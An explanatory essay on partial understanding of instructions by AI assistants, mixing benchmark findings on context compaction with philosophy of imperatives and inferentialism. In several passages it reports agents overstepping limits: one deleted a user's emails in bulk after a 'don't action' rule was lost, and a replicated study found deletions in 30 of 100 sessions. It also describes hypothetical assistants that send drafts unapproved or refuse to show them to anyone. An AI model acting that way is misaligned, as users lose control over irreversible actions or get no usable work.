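# What it means for an AI system to understand only part of a user's instruction

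## What an instruction contains and what it is to understand it

People give AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude instructions in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model writes a reply or, if it has access to tools, sends an email or edits a file. Most instructions ask for several things, and an assistant can get some right and miss the rest. The result often looks finished, so a partial failure is easier to overlook than a refusal.

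A lawyer might hand an assistant a contract and write, "Summarise this contract for my client in under 200 words, leave out the prices, and don't send it until I have checked it." This instruction has five explicit components and an implied sixth.

| Component | Wording | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Summarise this contract" | A short account of what the contract provides |
| Audience | "for my client" | Language that a reader without legal training can follow |
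| Length limit | "under 200 words" | 199 words at most |
| Exclusion | "leave out the prices" | No prices anywhere in the text |
| Condition on acting | "don't send it until I have checked it" | No message to the client before the lawyer approves |
| Purpose | None | The client learns what the contract commits them to |

An instruction, in this broad sense, is everything the user asks for, including what the user takes for granted. A requirement is any part of it that someone could check separately, which machine-learning papers usually call a "constraint". *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) gives a typical formal definition, in which an instruction consists of a task description and a set of constraints, and a model follows it only if the output meets every constraint. A few lines of code can check the lawyer's word limit, but a human or machine judge has to decide whether the wording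 suits the client.

The stated components are all familiar types. The taxonomy in *SEIF* (2026) has entries for word limits, audiences and exclusions. *AGENTIF* (2025) separates constraints that always apply from those that apply only under a condition. The ban on sending is conditional, since it ends once the lawyer has checked the draft. The purpose is harder to fit into these categories. A 150-word summary that never mentions the penalty for early cancellation could meet every stated requirement and still leave the client badly informed.

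If the assistant writes 180 words with no prices and holds the draft back, but fills it with "indemnify" and "force majeure", it has missed the audience. If the summary is clear and the assistant holds it, but one sentence mentions a fee of £4,000 a month, it has missed the instruction to leave out prices. If it writes exactly the summary the lawyer wanted but emails it to the client at once, it has missed the instruction to hold the draft. The lawyer can replace the jargon and delete the fee before the client sees them, but can't take back the email.

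How well a model meets one kind of requirement is a poor predictor of how well it meets another. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores models separately on 21 kinds of requirement. The models scored close to a perfect 1.0 on avoiding contradictions. On formatting the body of a text as lists with dashes, Meta's Llama 3 models scored 0.97 to 0.99, Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07. These are older models and the scores will have changed, but such a wide spread is hard to explain if following instructions is a single ability.

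### How a language model takes in an instruction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model then computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. To write a reply, it adds one token, processes the lengthened text, and repeats. This procedure has no built-in word counter, so a 200-word limit can affect the reply's length only by influencing a few hundred separate token choices.

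Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens, with more weight on those that matter in the context. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with a model linking "it" to the right noun earlier in a sentence. The lawyer's "don't send it" requires the same linking, because "it" refers to the summary, which does not exist yet, and not to the contract.

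The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and about a million for three other 2026 models. Long working sessions exceed even these limits. The software around the model then typically has it summarize the session, discards the older text and continues from the summary, which engineers call compaction.

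The model first learns to continue text, and then builds on that ability to learn to follow instructions. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner put it, cannot reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with good responses, and developers usually add a round of training on human rankings of answers.

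The context window normally opens with a system message, where the company deploying the assistant sets standing rules. The user's messages follow. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing who wrote what. The rules and the user's request may well conflict, for example when a law firm sets the rules and one of its lawyers makes the request.

### Understanding and compliance

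A system complies with an instruction if it does what the user asked, whether or not it understood. Understanding, in the sense relevant to partial failure, is an ability that comes in degrees and shows in behaviour. An assistant with a good grasp of a lawyer's instruction to "leave out the prices" omits them even when they are called "consideration" or appear in an annex, and restores them if the lawyer changes their mind. An assistant that only deletes figures with a pound sign has just part of that ability. Philosophers dispute whether language models understand in any fuller sense, but this ability can be measured either way.

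An AI system can easily comply with an instruction without understanding it. If a contract contains no prices, every summary of it follows an instruction to leave prices out. If an assistant has no email tool, it cannot send a draft too early. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model complies with a rule it has never received. The paper tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in long agent sessions that contained a standing rule, such as to draft emails but never send them, followed by a request that could lead the model to break it. The model complied 73.4% of the time when the rule was in the session and 27.8% of the time when it had never received the rule.

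That baseline changes how the other results read. After compaction the model complied in 31.8% of cases, which looks like a third of the way to full obedience. When the researchers restated the rule right before the request, compliance reached 99.7%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract what the model does unprompted and divide by the gain that was available:

(31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8) ≈ 5.5%

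So hardly any of the rule's effect had survived. Any raw compliance rate needs a similar correction before it says much about understanding.

A system can also comply reliably for the wrong reason, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence of why it complies. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to write recipes without five ingredients, including garlic and butter, but never stated the rule in training. The share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Yet when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that it would avoid but a traditional chef would use, it named fewer of the five than before training (an average of 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method, down from 0.48). It also became much worse at saying what a chef would normally put in the dish. With the method that rewarded avoidance,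 the share of answers that included at least one of the five fell from 93% to 14%. The model seems to have learned to suppress certain words, even when asked about someone else's cooking. However, the study tested a trained habit in one small model, not its response to a user's request, and the model predicted its own omissions fairly well when Agarwal simply asked what it would use.

A model can understand an instruction and still fail to follow it for several reasons, of which inability is the most often suspected. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, calls rules such as "no commas" "easy to understand but unforgiving", because one slip anywhere in the answer breaks them. He ran Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the pass rate on requirements of exact form by 8.5 percentage points, but by only about 2 points among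 pairs of answers of similar length. Much of the drop therefore came from changes in length, which fits the idea that a longer answer leaves more room to slip.

The assistant may also understand all of the lawyer's request and still decline it, if the firm's system message forbids it to write to clients. In other cases, an instruction conflicts with a habit. Summaries of contracts usually state the price, and a model with that habit may include it even when told to leave it out. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests this kind of conflict in small language models by pairing a familiar task with an instruction that runs against its usual objective, and it scores skill at the task separately from obedience. Senthil Kumar also cites earlier findings that models fail when a user tells them to underperform on purpose, which he attributes to trained habits rather than misreading.

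People also sometimes fail to follow instructions they understand, which psychologists call goal neglect. *Binet's Error* describes a task in which participants watch pairs of letters and digits flash by, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides on a cue. Participants often break these rules even though strict tests establish that they understand and remember them. According to *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, a person has to turn instructions into a working model of the task, and that model has limited capacity, so more parts are lost when the instructions are more complex. These findings show that breaking a rule is weak evidence of misunderstanding it, but they don't show that language models fail by the same mechanism.

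### Four places where a component can drop out

A count of violations doesn't show what went wrong in each case. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) reports such counts for 13 models on business questions, from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the lawyer finds a price in the summary, the count goes up by one, whichever of the four things happened.

The system may never have registered the exclusion. Perhaps the lawyer stated it last week in a conversation that is no longer in the context window. Or the words may be in the window, but nothing in the model's internal activity carries the information. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from that activity. Millière and Buckner's first condition for saying that a model represents something is that an internal state reliably carries information about it.

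Alternatively, the system may have registered the exclusion but taken "prices" to mean only the headline fee, so it left in the late-payment charges. Millière and Buckner describe how one could detect this type of error, using grammar as their example. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe finds "plural" in the model's activity, and researchers can correct the verb by shifting that activity towards "singular", then the model had the wrong information and acted on it.

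A system can also register a component correctly but not use it. A probe would then find the information, but changing that information would not change the output. Senthil Kumar has suggestive evidence of this from reasoning traces, the working text that some models write before they answer. For requirements that take planning, such as keeping count across a whole answer, he scored how closely the trace related to the rule. The score had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the answer obeyed the rule. However, he used a tool built for ranking search results, which can detect whether a trace is about the rule but not whether its reasoning is sound. The drop from 99.7% to 73.4% in the tests by Wang and colleagues may be another example. The rule was in the window both times, but in one case it was far back in a long session and in the other it was right beside the request. A behavioural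 test cannot show whether the model failed to register the distant rule or failed to use it.

Finally, the system may act on a component at first and lose it later. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction disappeared, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk while she typed orders to stop.

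That is one user's diagnosis of one accident, but Wang and colleagues reproduced the pattern. Their agent had the same kind of rule and deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message told it to carry on but did not authorise deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in 75 of the 100 overall. In the other 47 sessions where it was missing, the agent happened to delete nothing, which an observer would have recorded as compliance. When the rule was restated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

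How often compaction loses a rule depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that the compaction methods they tested kept on average 17% of the rules they had planted, mostly with smaller open-weight models and with rules unrelated to the surrounding text. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the exclusions. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing such a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that it can recover a description of the product from its own files anyway. In the lawyer's example, a half-finished contract summary would still show that the job was a short text for a client, but not that the assistant must not send it.

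## How an instruction divides into parts

An instruction's phrases are an unreliable guide to its parts. Each stated component of the lawyer's instruction has its own phrase, but an assistant can follow a single phrase only partly. Given "Leave out the prices", for example, it might remove the monthly fee but keep the late-payment charge. We therefore need a test for what counts as a part before we can say that a system understood part of an instruction.

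### Why a consequence is not always a part

An obvious test is that a part is whatever follows logically from the instruction. "Leave out the monthly fee" follows from "leave out the prices", and it seems to be a part of it. Commands are neither true nor false, so logicians need an indirect method to work out what follows from one. Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* describes a method that goes back to Dubislav and Jørgensen in the 1930s. Logicians take the sentence that describes the command as carried out, draw a conclusion from it in the usual way, and turn the conclusion back into a command.

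In *Imperatives and Logic* (1941), the legal philosopher Alf Ross showed that this method allows a strange inference. "You post the letter" entails "you post the letter or you burn it", because an "or" sentence is true whenever either side is true. So "Post the letter!" yields "Post the letter or burn it!", and someone who burns the letter has obeyed a command derived from the original. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights* gives an equivalent version, "If you don't mail the letter, then burn it!", which sounds even worse.

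The same steps work with any act in place of burning. "Hold the draft" yields "hold the draft or delete the contract", so an assistant that emails the draft at once and then deletes the contract has obeyed the derived command while disobeying the original. As Hansen points out, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived commands. A grader who gave credit for each of them would therefore give even that behaviour unlimited credit.

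Some logicians see no paradox here. Von Wright, often named as the founder of the logic of obligation, first found the inference odd and later called it "not in the least paradoxical". Hansen shows that it is harmless if "you ought to do A" means only that doing A is necessary to satisfy all the demands. If you have to post the letter, then you also have to post it or burn it, since nobody can do the first without doing the second. But this reading doesn't help divide an instruction into parts, because someone who burns the letter meets a necessary condition of full obedience without obeying any of the order.

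### Acts that comply and acts that contravene

Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, instead holds that the meaning of an imperative lies in the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it. He requires compliance to be exact, so every part of the action must be relevant to the command. Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, illustrates this with "Shut the door". Shutting the door and opening the window does not comply exactly, although it contains an action that does, shutting the door.

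A few rules extend this to longer commands:

- An act complies with "do A and B" if it combines an act that complies with A and an act that complies with B. Contravening either one contravenes the whole.
- An act complies with "do A or B" if it complies with either. Only an act that combines a contravention of A with a contravention of B contravenes it.
- An act complies with "don't do A" if it contravenes "do A", and the reverse. This works only if omissions count as acts.

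Under the first rule, an assistant that includes even one price in the summary has violated the whole instruction. Some of its actions, such as holding the draft back, may still comply with the other requirements.

### Three conditions for being a part

Davies's *Communicating in Contextual Ignorance* builds on Fine's work to define content parthood, the relation between a content and a larger content that includes it. The definition covers propositions, which are what declarative sentences express, in terms of the states of the world that make them true or false. For example, "Kurakhove is in Ukraine" is part of "Kurakhove is a town in Ukraine" because whatever makes the first true is part of what makes the second true.

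The version below is an adaptation for commands, which puts acts of compliance and contravention where Davies has states. Its first two conditions match the definition of entailment between commands that Elgin gives when he sets out Fine's system. The third carries over from Davies. A command P is a part of a command Q if and only if:

(a) every act that complies with Q contains an act that complies with P;

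(b) every act that complies with P belongs to some act that complies with Q;

(c) every act that contravenes P contains an act that contravenes Q.

An act counts as containing itself. Four pairs of commands show how the conditions work.

| P | Q | (a) | (b) | (c) | Is P a part of Q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post it or burn it | Post it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leave out the monthly fee | Leave out the prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
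| Write under 300 words | Write under 200 words | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Write at least 150 words | Write at least 200 words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Condition (b) excludes Ross's derived command, "post it or burn it", from the parts of the original. Burning the letter complies with the derived command, but it is not part of any act of posting the letter.

The looser word limit fails in the same way. A summary of fewer than 200 words also has fewer than 300, so (a) holds. A 320-word summary breaks both limits, so (c) holds. But a 250-word summary complies with "under 300 words", and no summary of fewer than 200 words contains it. An assistant that takes the limit to be 300 has therefore grasped a consequence of the lawyer's limit, not a part of it, and would comply with the lawyer's limit only by luck, for example if it happened to write 180 words.

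A 250-word text and a 2,000-word text both miss the word limit. The shorter one comes closer, and the lawyer will find it easier to cut, but coming closer doesn't count as complying with part of the instruction, because a part is something that the act fully complies with.

A minimum divides into parts differently from a maximum. Writing at least 200 words involves writing 150, so someone who stops at 150 has done part of the job. Davies makes the same point with "Melania is tall", where nobody can say exactly how tall a person has to be. Reaching a high threshold includes reaching any lower one, so the claim that Melania reaches the lower threshold is part of the claim that she reaches the higher one.

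One objection to condition (c) is that it adds nothing. Timothy Williamson has argued that someone who learns what would make a sentence true is not missing half its meaning, because this normally settles what would make it false. Fine takes the objection seriously and says he had raised a related problem himself. With a prohibition, it is at least easier to start from what would break it. Almost any text complies with "leave out the prices", so an assistant would learn much less from a list of compliant summaries than from a few sentences that break the rule.

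### Grasping a part without knowing the whole

Davies uses content parthood to explain how people can understand each other when the context doesn't settle exactly what a speaker said. His main example comes from the philosopher Buchanan. Chet and Tim are preparing for a party and have bought cases of imported bottled beer at a corner shop to serve from an ice-filled, pirate-themed bucket. Tim asks whether they are ready, and Chet replies, "Every beer is in the bucket."

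Chet is obviously talking about a limited set of beers. He could mean every beer they bought, every beer they will serve, every beer for their guests or every beer at the apartment. These are different claims, since a forgotten can in the fridge might make the last one false and leave the first one true. Tim can't tell from anything he can observe which one Chet meant.

According to Davies, Tim can look for a proposition that is part of every candidate instead of choosing one. The proposition that the beers from the shop are in the pirate bucket is part of all four. If one of those bottles were still in its case, Chet's sentence would be false on every reading. Tim can be confident that Chet said at least this much, and it is all he needs to know before the guests arrive.

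Davies directs this argument at four philosophers he calls pessimists. Each starts from the observation that context often leaves several candidates open, and draws a drastic conclusion from it.

Buchanan concludes that Chet cannot have meant any of the four candidates. He argues that a speaker means a proposition only if a hearer has to grasp it to understand the speaker. Tim could understand Chet by grasping any of the four, so he does not have to grasp any particular one. Davies replies that Tim does have to grasp the part the four have in common, because grasping a whole includes grasping its parts. So Chet can at least mean that part.

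Abreu Zavaleta argues that if Anna warns John that a box is heavy, two people will almost never take her to have expressed the same proposition, because the minimum weight that counts as "heavy" could be any of countless slightly different weights. Davies answers that both will take her to have said at least that the box is heavy enough to need a warning, which is enough to stop John from hurting his back.

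Bowker holds that a sentence in context can't have a meaning that nobody could know, and infers that sentences like Chet's express no proposition. Davies points out that the common part is knowable, so Bowker's principle allows the sentence to express it. He makes an exception for hearers who have reason to think they are missing something, such as a student who arrives late to a good lecture, understands parts of it and knows there is more. An assistant that continues from a summary of a long session has similar grounds for caution.

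Peet's worry is about knowledge. If Tim picks one candidate without evidence and it turns out to be true, he was lucky. Even if all the candidates are true, Chet may have checked only the one he meant. Davies answers that Tim can believe only what the candidates have in common, since Chet did check that. Peet had rejected a similar idea because he thought hearers often believe more than this. Davies thinks Peet's example adds information that narrows the candidates, so the richer belief is common to all those that remain. He adds that a sensible person who sees a figure in the fog concludes that someone is there, not that it is a particular actor.

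This last reply describes a rational hearer, and Davies accepts that people are not always rational. His argument doesn't show that a language model stops at the common part rather than guessing the rest. His formal treatment covers only simple declarative sentences, and he says his conclusions depend on someone extending it to other sentences, including conditionals. The lawyer's instruction falls outside that treatment both because it is a command and because it contains a condition.

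### Three readings of "the prices"

Suppose the contract sets a fee of £4,000 a month, a charge for late payment, a penalty for early cancellation and a cap of £100,000 on what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong. "The prices" could mean the monthly fee alone, everything the client may have to pay, or every sum of money in the document. If nothing else in the conversation shows which is meant, the assistant could leave out only the monthly fee, which all three readings cover, or it could leave out everything that any of them covers.

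| What "the prices" means | Summary omits only the monthly fee | Summary omits every sum |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly fee | Complies | Complies, but the client loses three useful figures |
| Every sum the client may have to pay | Contravenes | Complies, but the client loses the cap |
| Every sum in the contract | Contravenes | Complies |

"Leave out the monthly fee" is part of the exclusion on every reading, so the assistant can be sure of that much. But this common part is less useful to the assistant than it was to Tim, who only had to form a belief. By believing the common part, Tim believed less than Chet said but nothing false. The assistant has to produce a document, and if it leaves out only the monthly fee, the late-payment charge and the cancellation penalty stay in, which breaks the exclusion on two of the three readings.

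Leaving out every sum always complies with the exclusion, but it may defeat the purpose of the summary, because the client could sign without knowing what it costs to cancel. The assistant can reduce the damage by writing "you will pay a penalty if you cancel early" without the amount, but that may not be enough for a client who needs to know whether the penalty is £500 or £50,000. The lawyer may also miss the gap when they check the draft, since a missing figure is harder to spot than one left in by mistake.

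To do better than either policy, the assistant has to work out which reading the lawyer probably intended. This depends on contextual selection, the ability to use whatever is relevant to the request.

The lawyer may also have intended no particular reading. Davies distinguishes cases where a hearer can't tell what a speaker meant from cases where the speaker leaves the meaning open on purpose. His example of the second is the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who asks his podcast guests five questions based on remarks by Iris Murdoch and lets them decide what the questions mean. Similarly, the lawyer might have no view on whether a liability cap is a price and be happy for the assistant to decide, in which case either choice complies with the instruction. Both kinds of case involve underspecification, meaning that the words and the visible context leave several readings open, and the assistant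 may be unable to tell which kind it faces. But it can misunderstand the lawyer only if the lawyer had a particular reading in mind.

### Parts that do not stand alone

The word limit is harder than the exclusion to separate from the rest of the instruction. In *Compliance and Command III*, Fine discusses a similar difficulty in a puzzle by Forrester, in which someone tells a criminal to kill his rival gently if he kills her at all. Fine finds no clean way to detach the gentleness from the killing, even if the order is restated as one to add gentleness to the killing. Similarly, "in under 200 words" describes how the assistant should write the summary, and being brief is not a separate act.

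A length limit is a difficult case for the three conditions. "Summarise the contract" ought to be a part of "summarise the contract in under 200 words". Yet a 300-word summary seems to comply with the first instruction, and no summary of fewer than 200 words contains it, so condition (b) appears to fail. Requiring exact compliance offers a solution. Length is irrelevant to the bare task, so only the summarising, considered apart from its length, complies exactly with "summarise". Writing a short summary includes that summarising. But nobody can write a summary that has no length, so this part is an abstraction that the assistant could not carry out separately.

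Alternatively, one could treat the limit as a prohibition on writing 200 words or more. The assistant can obey this prohibition separately from the other requirements, but it can do so by writing nothing. An assistant that did nothing would also leave out the prices and not send the draft, so it would obey three of the five stated requirements.

Elgin raises a more general problem for any account that matches parts of a command with parts of an act. Jill tells Jack to fill one beaker with a red liquid and another with a blue one. Jack presses a button that fills the first beaker with red and half-fills the second with blue, and then he tops up the second from a jug. He has clearly done what she asked. But pressing the button did more than fill one beaker with red, and pouring from the jug only finished filling the other with blue. Fine's rule for "and" requires two acts, one that exactly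 complies with each half of the command, and Jack performed no such pair.

Many acts of writing are like Jack's. If the assistant writes "You pay a fixed fee each month", that one sentence summarises a clause, addresses a lay reader and leaves out a price. No part of the writing serves only to leave out the price. This is less of a problem for someone checking the result, because the finished beakers can still be divided into one full of red and one full of blue. Similarly, the lawyer can check whether the draft contains a price without knowing which of the assistant's acts kept it out.

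The condition on sending needs different treatment, because it tells the assistant what to do in more than one situation. Fine proposes that what complies with a conditional command is a plan, which assigns actions to circumstances. "Take an umbrella if it rains" calls for a plan on which one takes an umbrella in the rain. He imagines a robot that has to work out what to do from the information and instructions it is given, so it needs to know whether the condition holds. Fine remarks that it is little use telling someone to thank the gods on condition that the Continuum Hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. If the lawyer reads the draft in another program and never mentions it, an assistant that understands the condition perfectly could still wait indefinitely.

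Fine also notes that such commands usually have unstated exceptions. Someone who says to take an umbrella if it rains may not want this done in a strong wind. Taken strictly, "don't send it until I have checked it" stops applying once the lawyer has read the draft, even if they found a serious mistake. An assistant that understands the condition would still hold the draft in that case. The fact that an assistant hasn't sent the draft yet is very little evidence that it understands the whole plan.

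Obeying only part of an instruction can also leave the user worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Hansen reports an example by Weinberger in which someone ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. Playing the piano is part of the order, but playing it with the window open might be forbidden. Hansen comments that playing is necessary but not sufficient to satisfy the order.

An assistant that writes the right summary but emails it at once has obeyed four of the lawyer's five stated requirements, while the idle assistant has obeyed only three. But the idle assistant has wasted some of the lawyer's time, while the other may have given the client wrong advice in the lawyer's name.

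## Understanding as knowing what follows

An assistant can hold back the draft, as the lawyer asked, and still understand the request poorly. It might share a link to the draft with the client, or email it on Friday because the lawyer hasn't replied. Both are mistakes about what follows from the instruction. According to inferentialism, understanding an expression means mastering what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. The American philosopher Robert Brandom has worked out this view in detail, and it gives a fairly precise meaning to understanding part of an instruction.

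### Claims and their consequences

Inferentialism starts from material inferences, which are good because of what their words mean and not because of their logical form. *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore's critical review of one of Brandom's books, quotes two of his examples: if Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, then Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh, and if you see lightning now, you will hear thunder soon. No rule of logic connects "west" with "east", but someone who couldn't make that inference wouldn't have grasped either word. A thermostat responds reliably to cold but draws no conclusions from it, so on this view it has no concept of cold.

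Brandom treats a claim as a commitment that brings other commitments with it. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) holds that understanding what someone said means knowing what it commits them to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it. For example, a lawyer who tells the assistant "I've checked the draft" is committed to having read it. Reading it carefully would entitle them to the claim, meaning it would give them the right to make it. The claim is incompatible with "I haven't opened the file" because nobody can be entitled to both at once.

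People in a conversation keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls keeping score. He designed this account for claims, but an instruction also changes the score because it changes what the hearer must and may do.

| Event | Change to the score | Does the ban on sending apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer says, "Don't send it until I have checked it" | The assistant has to hold the draft | Yes |
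| The lawyer says, "I've checked it" | The lawyer takes on a commitment to having read the draft | No |
| The assistant rewrites a sentence | The lawyer's claim covers only the old version | Yes, for the new version |
| The lawyer says, "Actually, I only looked at the first page" | The lawyer withdraws the claim | Yes, for both versions |

After the assistant rewrites the sentence, "I've checked it" no longer has the same consequence, even though nobody has said anything new. What a remark commits someone to depends on other facts and on what else they have said. An assistant that stored "checked: yes" when the remark was made and never revisited it would miss this change.

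### Two consequences out of three

In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) says that people grasp what an expression means only to the extent that they can tell in practice what follows from it and what it follows from. He calls this kind of understanding "a more-or-less affair". A person can use a word meaningfully without knowing all of its consequences, but someone who has no idea of any of them attaches no meaning to it. By "in practice" he means that this is a skill, which a speaker can have without being able to state the inferences. For example, he says that a metallurgist understands tellurium, a metal-like element, better than he does because her training has taught her how to reason about it.

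At least three things follow from "don't send it until I have checked it":

- Sharing a link to the draft with the client counts as sending it.
- The lawyer's silence is not approval.
- A later edit may need a new check.

Suppose an assistant draws the first two conclusions and misses the third. It ignores the client's request for a link and waits through a weekend without a reply from the lawyer. On Monday the lawyer approves the draft. The assistant then notices an awkward sentence about the notice period, rewrites it and sends the summary. Until it made that edit, it behaved exactly like an assistant that understood the whole condition. It understood most of the condition, but it treated a check as covering the document, when a check covers only the version the lawyer read.

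This assistant's understanding of the condition cannot be scored as two-thirds, because the list of consequences has no natural end and some consequences matter more than others. Scheduling the email for tomorrow or pasting the text into a chat with the client would also count as sending. An assistant that overlooks scheduled emails may never need to schedule one, but almost every draft goes through a late edit.

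An assistant can also infer too much from an instruction. If it refuses to show the draft to anyone, the lawyer can't check it, so the condition can never be met. If it asks for a new check after deleting a double space, the lawyer will soon stop reading its requests. A test of understanding therefore has to include acts the instruction permits as well as acts it forbids.

Not all of these consequences are content parts of the instruction. "Don't share a link with the client" is one, but "silence is not approval" is about when the ban ends and isn't a command to comply with. An assistant could know everything the ban forbids and still send the draft too early because it misjudged when the ban ended.

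Some consequences reveal almost nothing about whether a system understands the instruction. An assistant that can derive Ross's "hold the draft or delete the contract" shows that it knows how "or" works, but it would draw the same kind of conclusion if "hold" were a nonsense word. An inferentialist therefore needs a way to tell which inferences matter for understanding.

### Which inferences fix a meaning

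Fodor and Lepore think that Brandom has no way to separate the inferences that determine a word's meaning from those that don't. If every inference counts, as semantic holism holds, then any difference in what two people infer from a word is a difference in what they mean by it. A lawyer infers a great deal from "this is a contract" that the client doesn't, so the two would mean different things by "contract". So would any two lawyers who disagree about a point of contract law. No two speakers would share a meaning, and all understanding between people would be partial.

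Counting only logical inferences doesn't help, because "that's a cat" and "that's a mat" have the same logical form and so would have the same meaning. The usual compromise is to count only analytic inferences, which hold because of what the words mean, such as the step from "cat" to "animal". Fodor and Lepore think this is the right approach but that Brandom can't take it. He wants to explain meaning in terms of inference, so his explanation would be circular if he used meaning to pick out the right inferences.

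They also object to the example of lightning and thunder. Thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not the rules of English. The quality of a material inference often depends on facts about the world, and everyone is ignorant of much of the world. They conclude that if grasping a concept required mastering all the material inferences that involve it, only God would have any concepts.

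A further objection, from Fodor and Lepore, is that inferential roles don't combine the way meanings do. People understand sentences they have never heard because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are arranged. But a lawyer, for example, might infer "someone should check this" from "this is a machine-written summary" without inferring it from "this is machine-written" or from "this is a summary". One couldn't have worked out that inference from the roles of the two parts.

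Brandom answers the worry that people who draw different inferences can't share a concept by arguing that concepts are norms. The meaning of "contract" depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones a particular person draws. A lawyer and a client can therefore use the same concept even though only the lawyer has mastered it. Fodor and Lepore reply that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to say which norms belong to the concept. If one person accepts the step from "dog" to "animal" and another rejects it, they disagree about which inferences are correct.

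Fodor and Lepore are no more persuaded by the example of the metallurgist. They ask what makes her concept of tellurium the same one the rest of us are struggling to grasp. They also suggest that she knows more about tellurium but doesn't understand the concept any better. Some defenders of inferential roles settle for similar meanings instead of identical ones, but Fodor and Lepore say nobody has worked out the details.

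Fodor and Lepore have shown that an inferentialist must explain where knowing a word ends and knowing about the world begins. Someone assessing the lawyer's assistant doesn't need that explanation. One could say that the assistant misunderstood "checked", or that it understood the word but didn't know that law firms expect a new check after an edit. The client receives an unchecked sentence either way. The consequences that matter to the assessment are those that change what the assistant ought to do, and they depend on the purpose of the instruction. The drawback of this answer is that it makes partial understanding relative to a purpose. The same assistant could understand the condition well enough for a birthday invitation, where nobody minds a late edit, but not for legal advice.

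The possibility that nobody shares a meaning is also less of a problem here. As Davies argues about the beers in the bucket, people can communicate if they share the part of the meaning that matters for what they are doing. The lawyer and the client can disagree about most of what follows from "contract" and still agree that the client has to pay every month.

### Having a concept without mastering it

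The philosopher Tyler Burge took a different view of incomplete understanding in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for example that his father had it too. The man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

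Burge holds that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along. The man wasn't using a private concept that covers both joints and thighs, because then his belief would have been true. To support this, Burge imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. His words would then express a different belief, which would be true. So what the man believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

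On this view, one can have a concept without mastering it. This explains why the assistant made a mistake in sending the edited draft, since the instruction means what the lawyer and other English speakers mean by it. If the assistant's own inferences determined what "checked" meant to it, it would have followed its own version of the instruction perfectly. Brandom's appeal to norms also explains the mistake, but he adds an account of what mastery would consist in, which Burge's example leaves open.

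The man with arthritis can rely on his community because he accepts correction from it. Whether a language model can do so is in dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss an example adapted from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, since it learned the name from texts whose writers were referring to him.

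Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who points out that he could hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to his pet aardvark. He would then have learned the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he would be using it to refer to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some very thin intention of this kind may be necessary. They admit they can't prove a model has one, but they see no clear argument that it can't have one.

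### What a model trained on text could satisfy

How much of this a language model could achieve depends on how much work inference has to do. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the book that Fodor and Lepore review, Brandom distinguishes three versions of inferentialism:

- **Weak inferentialism** holds that an expression has conceptual content only if it plays a role in inference. Other things may be necessary as well.
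- **Strong inferentialism** holds that a role in inference is enough, provided that "inference" is understood broadly. It then includes the step from seeing something to making a claim about it, and the step from accepting a claim to acting on it.
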